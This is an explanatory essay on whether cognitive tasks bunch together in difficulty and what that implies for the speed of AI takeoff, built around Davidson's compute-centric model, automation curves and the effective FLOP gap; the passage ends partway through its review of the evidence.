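# Whether tasks bunch together in difficulty, and what that implies for the speed of AI takeoff

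## Tasks, automation levels and takeoff speed

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. Forecasters disagree about whether this period will last months or decades. Much of the disagreement is about how much better AI must get, once it can do a fifth of all paid thinking work, before it can do the rest. If it needs to improve only a little, AI that can replace nearly everyone follows soon after the first big commercial successes. If it needs to improve enormously, people could live for a long time alongside AI that does some work well and other work not at all.

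*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) addresses this question with a quantitative model. Davidson wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and based the model on a way of describing work that he took from economics.

### Work as a set of tasks

Economists who study automation usually split production into many tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the examples of combine harvesters, which took over threshing, and industrial robots, which took over spot-welding in car plants. In the paper's model, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Output hardly changes at that moment, because the two costs are equal. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people.

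Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. The figure is rough because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to work out which tasks machines took over and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

Davidson applies the same scheme to cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes parts of manual jobs. A plumber performs cognitive tasks when looking at a leak, listening to the pipes and deciding what to do next, but not when turning the wrench. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* treats tasks as the smallest pieces of work, so AI either can or cannot do each one, and there are no partial successes to score.

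Tasks differ in importance, so Davidson weights each by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay for time spent on that task ÷ total pay for all tasks

In a hypothetical office, two employees each work 40 hours a week. A clerk on $20 an hour does only data entry. An accountant on $60 an hour spends 10 hours on data entry and 30 advising clients. Data entry takes up 50 of the 80 hours, or about 63% of the time, but it accounts for only $1,400 of the $3,200 in wages, so its weight is about 44%. If an AI could do only data entry, the office's automated share would be about 44%.

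The weights stay fixed at their 2020 values. This is a weakness because new tasks keep appearing and AI will create some of them, but without a fixed list, "50% of tasks" would mean something different every year.

### Why the remaining tasks matter so much

Doing 90% of the tasks does not necessarily produce 90% of the output. The gap depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. (Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that producers use when the inputs' relative price changes by one per cent.) If the elasticity is above one, tasks are substitutes, and plenty of one compensates for a shortage of another. If it is below one, they are complements, and the scarce task limits total output. For example, a restaurant with unlimited cooks and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter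 can reach.

Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity below one and call the tasks "weak links". In their simplest example, every task but one has infinite output, and total output still only equals the output of the remaining task. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of desktop computers. Their users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

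Davidson gives rough numbers for this. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people move to the other half and do twice as much of each, so output doubles as long as AI at least keeps pace on its own half. With his best guess for the strength of the bottleneck, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would multiply output by only another four. The total gain is therefore between twofold and eightfold until AI can do some of the remaining tasks. AI research is also a bundle of tasks, so the same bottleneck limits how much a partly capable AI can speed up the development of its successors.

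Growth models can avoid dividing research into tasks by measuring research labour as a single quantity, as older models do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and uses tasks instead. That seems right, at least for research, where some steps are too hard for weaker workers no matter how many work on them.

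### Performing a task and automating it

Davidson says AI can *readily perform* a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and reorganise work around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. AI that can do the task in a demonstration, but would take five years of restructuring to put to use, does not meet this definition.

AI can *readily automate* a task if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to run all the copies needed to replace the people who do it. If an AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks but there were only enough chips to run one copy, it could readily automate almost none of them. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses email as an example. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones a day before it can replace them all.

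The distinction matters little in Davidson's simulations. Computing power for running AI is rarely the constraint, except when highly capable AI takes little computing power to train and so arrives while chips are still scarce. Tadepalli finds more cause for concern about AI research done with a fixed stock of chips. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the work it gets out of each unit of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of his simulated cases.

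The two meanings also overlap in practice, because extra computing power can let one copy of an AI model work on a problem for longer instead of running more copies. The research group Epoch AI allows for this in *GATE* (2025), its economic model of automation. Drawing on estimates from 2023, *GATE* assumes that a 10- to 100-fold increase in the computing power used to run an AI model can substitute for about a tenfold increase in training, up to a limit beyond which only a larger training run works.

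### Effective compute

To say how much "better" AI has to get, Davidson needs a scale. He uses effective compute: the computing power that goes into training a model, adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. The basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. For the largest training run of the day,

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

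Davidson measures software efficiency relative to a base year, 2020. If today's algorithms need half as many operations as those of 2020 to reach the same result, software efficiency is 2, and each operation today is worth two from 2020. The following example uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Earlier run | Later run | Growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | 100 million | 1 billion | ×10 | 1.0 |
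| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | ×2 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency | 1 | 5 | ×5 | 0.7 |
| Effective compute | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | ×100 | 2.0 |

The later run uses only 20 times as many physical operations, but better algorithms make it worth 100 times as much.

The last column shows why forecasters plot effective compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step is a multiplication by ten. The three factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and readers can see how much of the progress came from money, chips or algorithms. Steady percentage growth also becomes a straight line. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, each order of magnitude takes two years. The values are also too far apart for an ordinary axis. Davidson put the largest training run in mid-2022 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and his median guess for AI that could perform all cognitive tasks was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

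Effective compute combines all progress into one number, which has drawbacks. Epoch AI acknowledges that *GATE* reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out the availability and quality of data. Davidson's model also leaves out data. Tadepalli uses the term differently, to mean the research labour that AI supplies when it runs, excluding training.

### Milestones and takeoff speed

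Takeoff speed is the time between two automation milestones. Davidson mostly counts the years between the point where AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and the point where it could readily automate all of them. (Fewer years means a faster takeoff.) If one knows the distance between the milestones in effective compute, the calculation is a division:

years of takeoff = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

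The *Takeoff speeds report* works through a case with a distance of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software efficiency at 40%. Because these rates are continuously compounded, they add up to 110% a year, or roughly half an order of magnitude, and crossing the distance takes about 13 years. In a fuller model, the speed changes along the way because AI that can do some research tasks helps produce further progress.

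Davidson measures takeoff from 20% to 100% automation. He thought 5% too low a starting point because a few one-off successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach it, and 50% too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. At 20% the stakes are large but not yet overwhelming. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to pay for labour, so 20% of labour's share was about $10 trillion a year. The endpoint is more natural because it is where AI could replace all human cognitive output. Still, Davidson calls the starting point "fairly arbitrary", and other people measure takeoff over different ranges. In Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, takeoff starts at human-level AI, where Davidson's measure stops.

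The discussion so far concerns AI's capabilities, but its economic effects can take off more slowly or more quickly. If regulation kept capable systems out of most industries and loosened only over decades, a fast takeoff in capabilities would produce a slow one in the economy. If firms instead adopted advanced AI much more quickly than they adopted weaker AI, the economic effects would arrive over a shorter period than the capabilities. Economic effects could also lag behind capabilities if there were not enough machines and buildings for AIs to work with. In that case, going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AIs might raise world output by much less than a factor of two.

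Davidson suspects that the economic takeoff is more important than the capabilities takeoff, but he trusts his forecasts of capabilities more because they need fewer assumptions about law, equipment and adoption. However, capabilities are much harder to observe than output, which statisticians report every quarter. Nobody publishes the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform. He admits there is some risk that such measures are concepts made up for a growth model, with no grounding in reality.

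### Time horizons

The time horizon is an attempt to measure capability directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They paid skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and recorded how long each one took. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Others take a full working day, such as making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, and for each system the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

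probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, β sets how sharply the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the length of task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work unattended, as people often assume. It adds that AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't measure the share of work that AI can automate. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job made up of eight-hour days, because most paid work is messier than METR's tasks, which come mainly from software, machine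 learning and cybersecurity, have clear criteria for success, and suit a newcomer with little background knowledge.

### The automation curve

Within one field, the time a task takes people is a tolerably good measure of how hard it is for AI. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. Across fields, the measure can be badly misleading. As the roboticist Moravec (1998) explained in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, people are good at things that mattered for survival over a long period and poor at things that did not. Long division is slow and laborious for a person but trivial for a machine, while crossing a crowded room is easy for a person and hard for a machine.

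Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. Improving computers are like water rising slowly over this land. By his account, the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century before he wrote, had since reached the foothills, and would cover the peaks in about another fifty years if it kept rising at the same rate.

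Davidson adapts the picture by making each task's area of land proportional to what people earned from that task in 2020 or, in a model of AI research, to its share of research work. The height of the land is the effective compute AI needs to readily perform the task, on a logarithmic scale, and the water level is the effective compute of the largest training run so far. The fraction of land under water is the fraction of tasks AI can perform. If there are also enough chips to run the AI on those tasks, this fraction is the automated share, f.

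The automation curve plots f, the share of tasks AI can perform, against the effective compute used to train it. The curve starts near zero and ends at 100%. It never falls, because tasks that can be automated at one level of compute can also be automated at any higher level. It is steeper where more tasks require about the same amount of compute. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20% to 100% of tasks would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute.

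The picture assumes that the water is at the same level everywhere. A new training method might instead raise it a lot for programming and hardly at all for negotiation. Davidson's model and *GATE* both leave out that possibility. In both, tasks are automated in a fixed order as effective compute grows.

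## What bunching means, and the arguments for and against it

In the landscape picture, the height of the land at each task is that task's threshold: the effective compute at which AI can first readily perform it. Anyone who knew the threshold and weight of every task could work out the automation curve by adding up:

f(C) = total weight of all tasks with thresholds at or below C

Statisticians call such a curve a cumulative distribution. Its slope is the share of tasks that AI becomes able to do per order of magnitude of effective compute. Tasks bunch if a large share of them, by weight, have thresholds within a narrow range, so that the curve climbs steeply there. Bunching is a matter of degree. Its position also matters, because a bunch among the easiest fifth of tasks would not narrow the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation.

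Suppose an economy consists of ten tasks that each account for 10% of pay, and AI can already do two of them. If the thresholds lie a tenth of an order of magnitude apart, the tasks bunch tightly, and AI needs only about six times as much effective compute to do all ten, a gap of 0.8 orders of magnitude. If the thresholds lie a full order of magnitude apart, the tasks are widely spread, and AI needs 100 million times as much, a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

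The same economy could also have a long tail, with nine tasks bunched tightly and the tenth five orders of magnitude beyond them. AI would then need about five times as much effective compute to go from doing two tasks to doing nine, and another 100,000 times as much to do the last one. The total gap between two tasks and all ten, 5.7 orders of magnitude, would make the tasks look evenly spread even though most of them are bunched.

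The slope also determines how fast automation proceeds:

share of tasks automated per year = share of tasks per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude gained per year

If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, AI automates another 5% of tasks each year in the evenly spread economy and another 50% in the tightly bunched one. That difference could affect economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that enough automation in a short time could push annual growth in world output above 30%, though perhaps only temporarily.

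### What bunching is not

Bunching can produce a fast takeoff without a sudden jump in capability. If tasks are close together in difficulty, AI that improves at a steady rate will master them in quick succession. Davidson thinks takeoff will probably be continuous but may still be very fast. He gives only about a 6% chance to a substantial jump around the human range, meaning one equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. A jump can also occur without bunching, and a large enough one would take AI past even a wide gap in difficulty between tasks.

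A single general ability behind all tasks would not guarantee bunching either. The Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises interviews with four researchers who thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. One of them, the newsletter's author, nevertheless expects AI to overtake people on many tasks at about the same time. He reasons that a few underlying factors, such as the ability to absorb culture, let people learn so many things so quickly, and that almost every task needs near-human levels of those factors. The bunching depends on this last claim, because tasks that draw on the same factors could still need very different levels of them.

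Bunching concerns what AI can do, not how soon firms use it. The two overlap slightly, because Davidson's "readily perform" includes some of the work of adoption. The work of fitting AI into a workflow can therefore raise a task's threshold, but a regulator's delay can't.

### Arguments for bunching

Different jobs involve many of the same tasks. Giving a presentation, for example, involves learning about the subject, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it. Each of these steps breaks down into smaller ones, such as searching for relevant articles, that many other jobs also require. If most jobs draw on the same pool of basic tasks, then until AI can do nearly all of those tasks, it will lack something that nearly every job needs.

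The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a toy example. There are 100 basic tasks, and each job needs 90 of them. Using AI for part of a job is so awkward that it isn't worthwhile until AI can do 80 of the job's 90 tasks. AI becomes able to do the basic tasks one at a time, in random order.

When AI can do k of the 100 basic tasks, it can do on average 0.9 × k of the 90 that a job needs. This average reaches 80 when k is about 89. By chance, some jobs reach 80 at a slightly lower or higher k, but the differences are small because any two jobs need mostly the same tasks. If each job needs a random 90 of the 100, the probabilities are as follows.

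| Basic tasks AI can do | Share of jobs in which using AI pays |
|---|---|
| 85 | under 1% |
| 86 | 3% |
| 87 | 12% |
| 88 | 34% |
| 89 | 71% |
| 90 | 100% |

Once AI can do 90 basic tasks, the outcome is certain, because no job can include more than the ten that remain. Since a task counts towards the automated share only once using AI for it pays, that share climbs from about 3% to 90% while AI learns four more basic tasks. Full automation of jobs comes later and even more abruptly. When AI can do 99 basic tasks, it can do every part of only 10% of jobs, and the other 90% all need the one basic task it still can't do.

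The strength of this argument depends on how much jobs overlap in the tasks they need, and Davidson offers no data for the figure of 90. The change would be far more gradual if each job needed only ten of the 100 basic tasks and AI were worth using once it could do nine of them. AI would then be worth using in about 14% of jobs when it could do 70 basic tasks, and in 74% when it could do 90.

The toy case also counts basic tasks without considering how much effective compute separates them. If the thresholds for the last ten basic tasks spanned five orders of magnitude, AI would start doing parts of nearly all jobs at about the same time but still be very far from completing them. So shared subtasks are a good reason to expect the middle of the automation curve to be steep, but a weaker reason to expect its end to be close.

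The toy case also assumes that using AI for part of a job is awkward, which is itself an argument for bunching. An AI might be able to write a presentation from a plan in the right format, but somebody would still have to produce that plan. If preparing the AI's inputs and checking its outputs takes as long as doing the work, using it saves no time. This problem goes away once the AI can also do the steps before and after. On this view, AI becomes useful for many tasks only when it can do almost the whole job, so the milestone of 20% automation comes late, shortly before full automation.

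Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, worked this idea into an economic model. They treat production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row, passing its output from one to the next, so that a person checks only the last. They call such a run a chain. If the AI fails anywhere in the chain, the person has to start it again, so the expected time is

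time to manage one attempt ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the AI's probability of success at one step. Lengthening the chain adds no checking but makes failure more likely.

The order of the steps therefore matters as well as their difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, each step takes five units of time to do by hand or one unit to manage if AI does it. AI always succeeds at the easy steps but succeeds at the hard ones only a tenth of the time. A job with five easy and five hard steps takes 50 units entirely by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best use of AI reduces this to 30. If the easy steps all come first, AI can do them as one chain that takes one unit to manage, and the total is 26.

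Another example has only two steps. The first is short but needs a highly skilled worker, and it is hard for AI. The second is long, needs less skill and is easy for AI. Demirer and colleagues measure the quality of AI from 0 to 1, as its chance of completing a task of standard difficulty. Below a quality of 0.25, the firm does best without AI, at a cost of 18. Between 0.25 and 0.77, it uses AI for the easy step alone, and the cost falls gradually to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the firm does best by chaining both steps together under one less skilled worker, and the cost falls steeply, reaching 2 when the AI is perfect. Improving the AI from 0.77 to 1 saves almost twice as much as the much larger improvement from 0.25 to 0.77.

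Some evidence suggests that firms and workers use AI in this way. Demirer and colleagues combined a database of the tasks in each occupation with people's ratings of which tasks suit AI and Anthropic's data on where people use it. They found that the tasks people give to AI tend to be adjacent. Occupations whose suitable tasks are scattered use AI less than occupations with the same share of suitable tasks grouped together. People are also more likely to give a task to AI if they give it the neighbouring tasks. One weakness is that the order of the tasks came from a GPT model, not from watching people work.

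These results support bunching within a job more than across the economy. Teachers who lecture do much of their preparation in one block, which suits a chain, whereas tutors mix preparation with constant exchanges with a student. Lecturing and tutoring would therefore be reorganised at different levels of AI quality. When Demirer and colleagues add up many firms that differ in how well they can use the same AI, the firms' sharp switches combine into a smooth production function for the whole economy. Their scale of AI quality also differs from effective compute, so costs that fall steeply as quality rises may not fall steeply as effective compute grows.

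People can also reduce the awkwardness by redesigning their work. In *Automation As Colonization Wave*, the economist Hanson (2019) found that the features that predict which jobs get automated had hardly changed in twenty years, while jobs had become better suited to automation. If employers keep adapting jobs, AI can take over parts of a job well before it can do all of it. Davidson accepts that decades of rearranging workflows would weaken his argument, but his simulations suggest that AI will cross even a large gap in less than 20 years.

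A third argument for bunching comes from comparing brains. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that human brains have only about three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, yet people can do vastly more. According to a comment under *The Curve of Capability*, a LessWrong post, natural selection added slightly more complexity and four times the computing power to a chimpanzee, and the result was a huge jump in capability. Among people, larger brains also go with somewhat higher IQ. If extra computing power helps AI the way it seems to help brains, a modest increase could take AI from doing a few jobs to doing nearly all of them.

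*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes a related argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. By measures such as brain structure or the number of neurons, the difference between two people is trivial compared with the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee, though people imagine the latter to be about equal to the distance from an ordinary person to Einstein. If so, AI that improved at a steady pace along the whole scale would spend very little time between the least and the most able human worker.

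It is far from clear that brain size alone explains the difference between people and chimpanzees. If human brains also have an important new design, then a single design change can transform what a brain can do, which is a reason to expect sudden jumps. Hanson doubts that innovation usually works this way, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view.

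The evidence on the human range is also mixed. Slate Star Codex observed in 2017 that self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst and best human drivers, even though driving relies on perception and movement, which human brains evolved to handle. That suggests a wider range than Yudkowsky's picture allows, but a delay of a few years is weak evidence of how much effective compute separates bad drivers from good ones.

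The more serious problem is that machines' abilities don't rise together the way animals' abilities tend to. As the *Takeoff speeds report* points out, a person with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers mentally, but a calculator can. AI can therefore start taking over work before it is as intelligent as a weak human worker, much earlier than a comparison with brains would suggest. Davidson treats the gaps he derives from brain comparisons as low-end estimates for this reason.

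### Arguments for spread

In *Lognormal Jobs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson makes the simplest case that tasks are spread out in difficulty. He supposes that computers need a certain amount of computing power to replace people in each kind of job, and that these amounts follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. When computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm rises at a constant rate, so computers displace people at a roughly steady rate. Hanson thinks this is more or less what has happened.

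Thresholds that follow a lognormal distribution can still be bunched. If σ is their standard deviation in orders of magnitude, going from 20% to 80% automation takes about 1.7 × σ. That is about five orders of magnitude if σ is 3, but less than one if σ is 0.5. The disagreement is therefore about the width of the bell curve. Hanson also allows that jobs may clump along it, giving "bursts and lulls" in automation.

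A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that the curve is narrow. Perception and control of movement use a large part of the human brain, and there was evolutionary pressure to keep brains small, so these functions probably can't run on much less. If many jobs also use a sizeable part of the brain, then soon after computers become powerful enough for some of those jobs, they will be powerful enough for the others. If hardware is what limits automation, the commenter expected a flurry of automation lasting about a decade, but conceded that many jobs might need far less hardware than the brain devotes to them, because humans didn't evolve to do office work efficiently.

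The reply was that the requirements of real jobs vary widely. Work that needs more ability than people have doesn't get done, and much of the work people do needs far less. There is no obvious reason for many jobs to be close to the limit of human ability.

The commenter answered that once machines take the easy jobs, people move into the hard ones, so employment ends up concentrated near the limit. This matters for Davidson's measure, which gives almost no weight to work that machines had already taken over by 2020. But this selection removes tasks only from the easy end of the distribution, so the hard end stays as spread out as before.

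Machines have uneven strengths, as Moravec described, and this is a more direct reason to expect tasks to be spread out in difficulty. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists many sources of this unevenness. AI has an advantage on tasks where it helps to memorise a great deal or never lose concentration, tasks that resemble its training data, and tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Tasks without these features need more effective compute.

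The essay *On Jaggedness* observes that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, with the best rising continuously and the worst still well below human level. A widening gap is evidence of a long takeoff only if the weak areas are improving slowly, because once AI can replace people at a task, getting even better at it doesn't increase the share of tasks that are automated.

Unevenness also doesn't guarantee a gradual economic transition. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a growth model that Hanson published in 2001, in which expensive AI at first does only the tasks where its advantage over people is greatest. Output grows at 4.3% a year before AI is widely used. The transition is still rapid, and growth then rises towards the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at about 40% a year.

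Slow feedback may also make some thresholds much higher than others. An AI that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback immediately, but one that runs a company may have to wait months for evidence of whether a decision was good. Davidson uses Ajeya Cotra's concept of horizon length, which is the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to it has improved its performance. (This differs from METR's time horizon, which is about how long tasks take people.) Training with a longer horizon takes more computing power, so tasks that require it could have thresholds several orders of magnitude higher.

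That argument fails if AI can learn a long task mostly from short ones, as people often do. Davidson suspected that developers would train fully capable AI with shorter horizons than the hardest tasks seem to require. He also thought the concept's usefulness was debatable, and gave it little weight unless full automation required enormous computing power.

Some tasks produce few records that AI could learn from. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which the data needed to automate a task comes from doing it. In the simplest version, data from one task is useless for any other and the stock of machines is fixed. Automation can start quickly, but the share of tasks done by people then declines as a power law, which is much slower than exponential decay. If that share were, for example, inversely proportional to time and fell to 10% after ten years, it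 would not reach 1% until year 100. Machines could do these last tasks, but people keep them because they do them more cheaply.

Farboodi and colleagues find that when data from one task helps with similar ones, automation can spread from task to task. If chains of similar tasks connect the whole economy, AI eventually automates all of it. Until then, the pattern of automation depends on which tasks are similar. A core of closely related tasks may be automated quickly while data that would help the rest of the economy becomes available only slowly. Tasks within a similar group are therefore automated close together because they share data, while scarce data spreads out the automation of different groups.

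Companies are also trying to produce the missing data deliberately. Farboodi and colleagues mention simulated workplaces in which an AI can practise with an email inbox, a messaging account and a web browser. Their model doesn't include such data, which could allow the tasks slowest to be automated to be automated sooner. Simulation probably works better for tasks done in office software than for work whose results take years to appear.

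The final source of spread is how reliable an AI must be to be useful at a task. An AI that makes a mistake in one of every hundred emails may still be a useful assistant, but one that makes a serious mistake on one of every hundred car journeys is useless as a driver. Long tasks require even higher reliability at each step. If an AI has a 99% chance of completing each step and can't correct its errors, it gets through ten steps 90% of the time and through 100 steps only 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps with 99% reliability, it needs a success rate of 99.99% on each step.

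In general, a task ten times as long requires about a tenth of the error rate per step. Whether this spreads thresholds out depends on how fast errors fall as effective compute grows. If each tenfold increase in effective compute cut errors by nine-tenths, tasks of ten steps and tasks of 1,000 would be only two orders of magnitude of compute apart. If it halved them, they would be nearly seven apart. Checking can also substitute for reliability. Where a person or another program can easily recognise a bad answer, the AI can try again, as it does in the model of chained steps. This doesn't work for driving, because a car in traffic can't go back and retry after a mistake.

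Both sides could be right about different kinds of work. Hanson suggests in his replies on Overcoming Bias that thresholds may be a mixture of two distributions, a wide one for jobs that use little of the brain's capacity and a narrow one for jobs that use most of it. Computers would then displace people at a steady rate for a long time, then suddenly faster as they approached the narrow group. He guesses that most jobs belong to the wide group. But if most belong to the narrow group instead, past automation would have looked about as steady, because computers would not yet have reached that group.

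## One number for the distance between milestones

Anyone who wants to simulate takeoff has to choose a distribution of task difficulty, even though nobody knows how wide it is. Davidson describes the distribution mainly by its width, which he calls the effective FLOP gap. It is how much more computing power developers would need to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them, if they used the algorithms of 2020 both times. In orders of magnitude:

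gap = log₁₀(effective compute for 100% of tasks) − log₁₀(effective compute for 20% of tasks)

This number measures only the total width, so a long tail can make it large even when most tasks are bunched together. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson calls it the "difficulty gap" and asks, "How wide is the hump?"

The length of takeoff is the gap divided by the orders of magnitude gained per year. Davidson estimated that speed from how quickly people might invest once they recognised what AI was worth. He expected the largest training run to gain about 0.7 orders a year while developers could still put a growing fraction of the world's AI chips into it, and 0.4 after that. The average is about 0.5, so takeoff lasts eight years for his central gap of four orders. This ignores AI's own contribution to research, which shortens takeoff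 in his simulations. Davidson's framework extends an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which used a growth rate of 0.36 orders a year, later falling to 0.26. At those rates, the same gap takes between 11 and 15 years to cross.

The slides vary both the gap and the speed of crossing it. In the middle case, the gap is 3.5 orders of magnitude and the speed is 1.3 a year, so takeoff lasts about three years. An aggressive case, with one order of magnitude at two a year, takes half a year, and a conservative one, with eight at 0.5 a year, takes 16 years. The longest takeoff is 32 times the shortest, with a factor of eight from the gap and a factor of four from the speed. The total effective compute that full automation requires was the only input Davidson considered both more important and more uncertain than the gap.

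### From two anchors to a curve

The gap gives only the distance between the milestones, so Davidson also had to estimate where one of them falls. He started from Cotra's forecast, which uses comparisons with brains and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computing power developers would have needed to build transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. The median was 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson raised this to 10³⁶ for AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks, because it is probably harder to build than transformative AI. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI that can do 20% of tasks would need 10³² FLOP.

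A simulation also requires an estimate of what AI can do at every other level of effective compute. Davidson fills in the rest of the curve with what the *Takeoff speeds report* calls a "pretty hacky method". The model's code divides the gap into seven equal steps below full automation. It puts 50% of tasks four steps down, 20% seven steps down, and so on, then connects these points with straight lines on the logarithmic scale. In the central case, each step is 0.57 orders of magnitude.

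| Share of tasks AI can perform | Steps below full automation | Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks added per order of magnitude since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5 | 10³⁰ | |
| 5% | 9.5 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 9% |
| 10% | 8.5 | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 9% |
| 20% | 7 | 10³² | 12% |
| 50% | 4 | 5 × 10³³ | 18% |
| 100% | 0 | 10³⁶ | 22% |

Davidson chose the figures in the last column to rise because each recent order of magnitude seemed to have made very few tasks automatable, and he expected later ones to add progressively more. As a result, the curve is steepest just before 100% and has no tail. That is a lot to assume for a convenient formula, but Davidson suspected that the curve's exact shape mattered much less than its width.

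Going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes about two further orders of magnitude, half as many as going from 20% to 100%. Davidson's own best guess was that the earlier stretch was at least as long as the later one, but he didn't use it because it would have ruled out too many scenarios. Suppose full automation needs 10³⁰ FLOP and the stretch from 20% to 100% is four orders of magnitude. If the earlier stretch is also four, AI can do 1% of tasks at 10²² FLOP. Developers had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single training run by 2022, so AI should have been able to do much more than 1% of tasks, worth far more than $500 billion a year. Estimates of AI revenue were between $10 billion and $100 billion.

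Because the early part of the curve is tied to the gap, raising the compute requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest ones, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Suppose somebody decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, but leaves the 20% milestone at 10³². The gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, every step gets longer, and the requirement for the easiest tasks falls from 10³⁰ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁸.

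The model has a second, smaller gap for the computing power needed to run AI. Davidson's central estimate is that AI able to do every task takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to run, and AI able to do 20% of tasks takes 10¹⁵. This gap is two orders of magnitude, compared with four for training. The difference comes mostly from the scaling rule DeepMind researchers published with their Chinchilla language model in 2022. Under this rule, a model ten times larger should also be trained on ten times as much data, so it takes 100 times as much computing power to train but only ten times as much to run.

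The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical outline of the simulation, uses the level of automation as an input to three production functions: goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Davidson sets slightly lower thresholds for the research tasks. A mistake about the gap therefore affects both the simulated economy and the speed at which AI improves.

### The evidence for four orders of magnitude

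Davidson based his estimate on eight kinds of evidence and gave each a weight from 1 to 5. His numbers are guesses, mostly from 2022, when the largest training run he knew of was for Google's language model PaLM. He published them in 2023.

If full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP, the largest training run so far has used 3 × 10²⁴, and AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, then the gap between the milestones must be less than 11.5 orders of magnitude. This reasoning is sound, but the limit is only as reliable as the 10³⁶ figure.

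The weaknesses of AI in 2022 lower the upper limit on the gap. After trying GPT-2 and GPT-3 and looking at papers on scaling, Davidson thought that even a training run 300 times larger than the largest at the time, or about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of tasks. If he was right, the gap is less than nine orders of magnitude.

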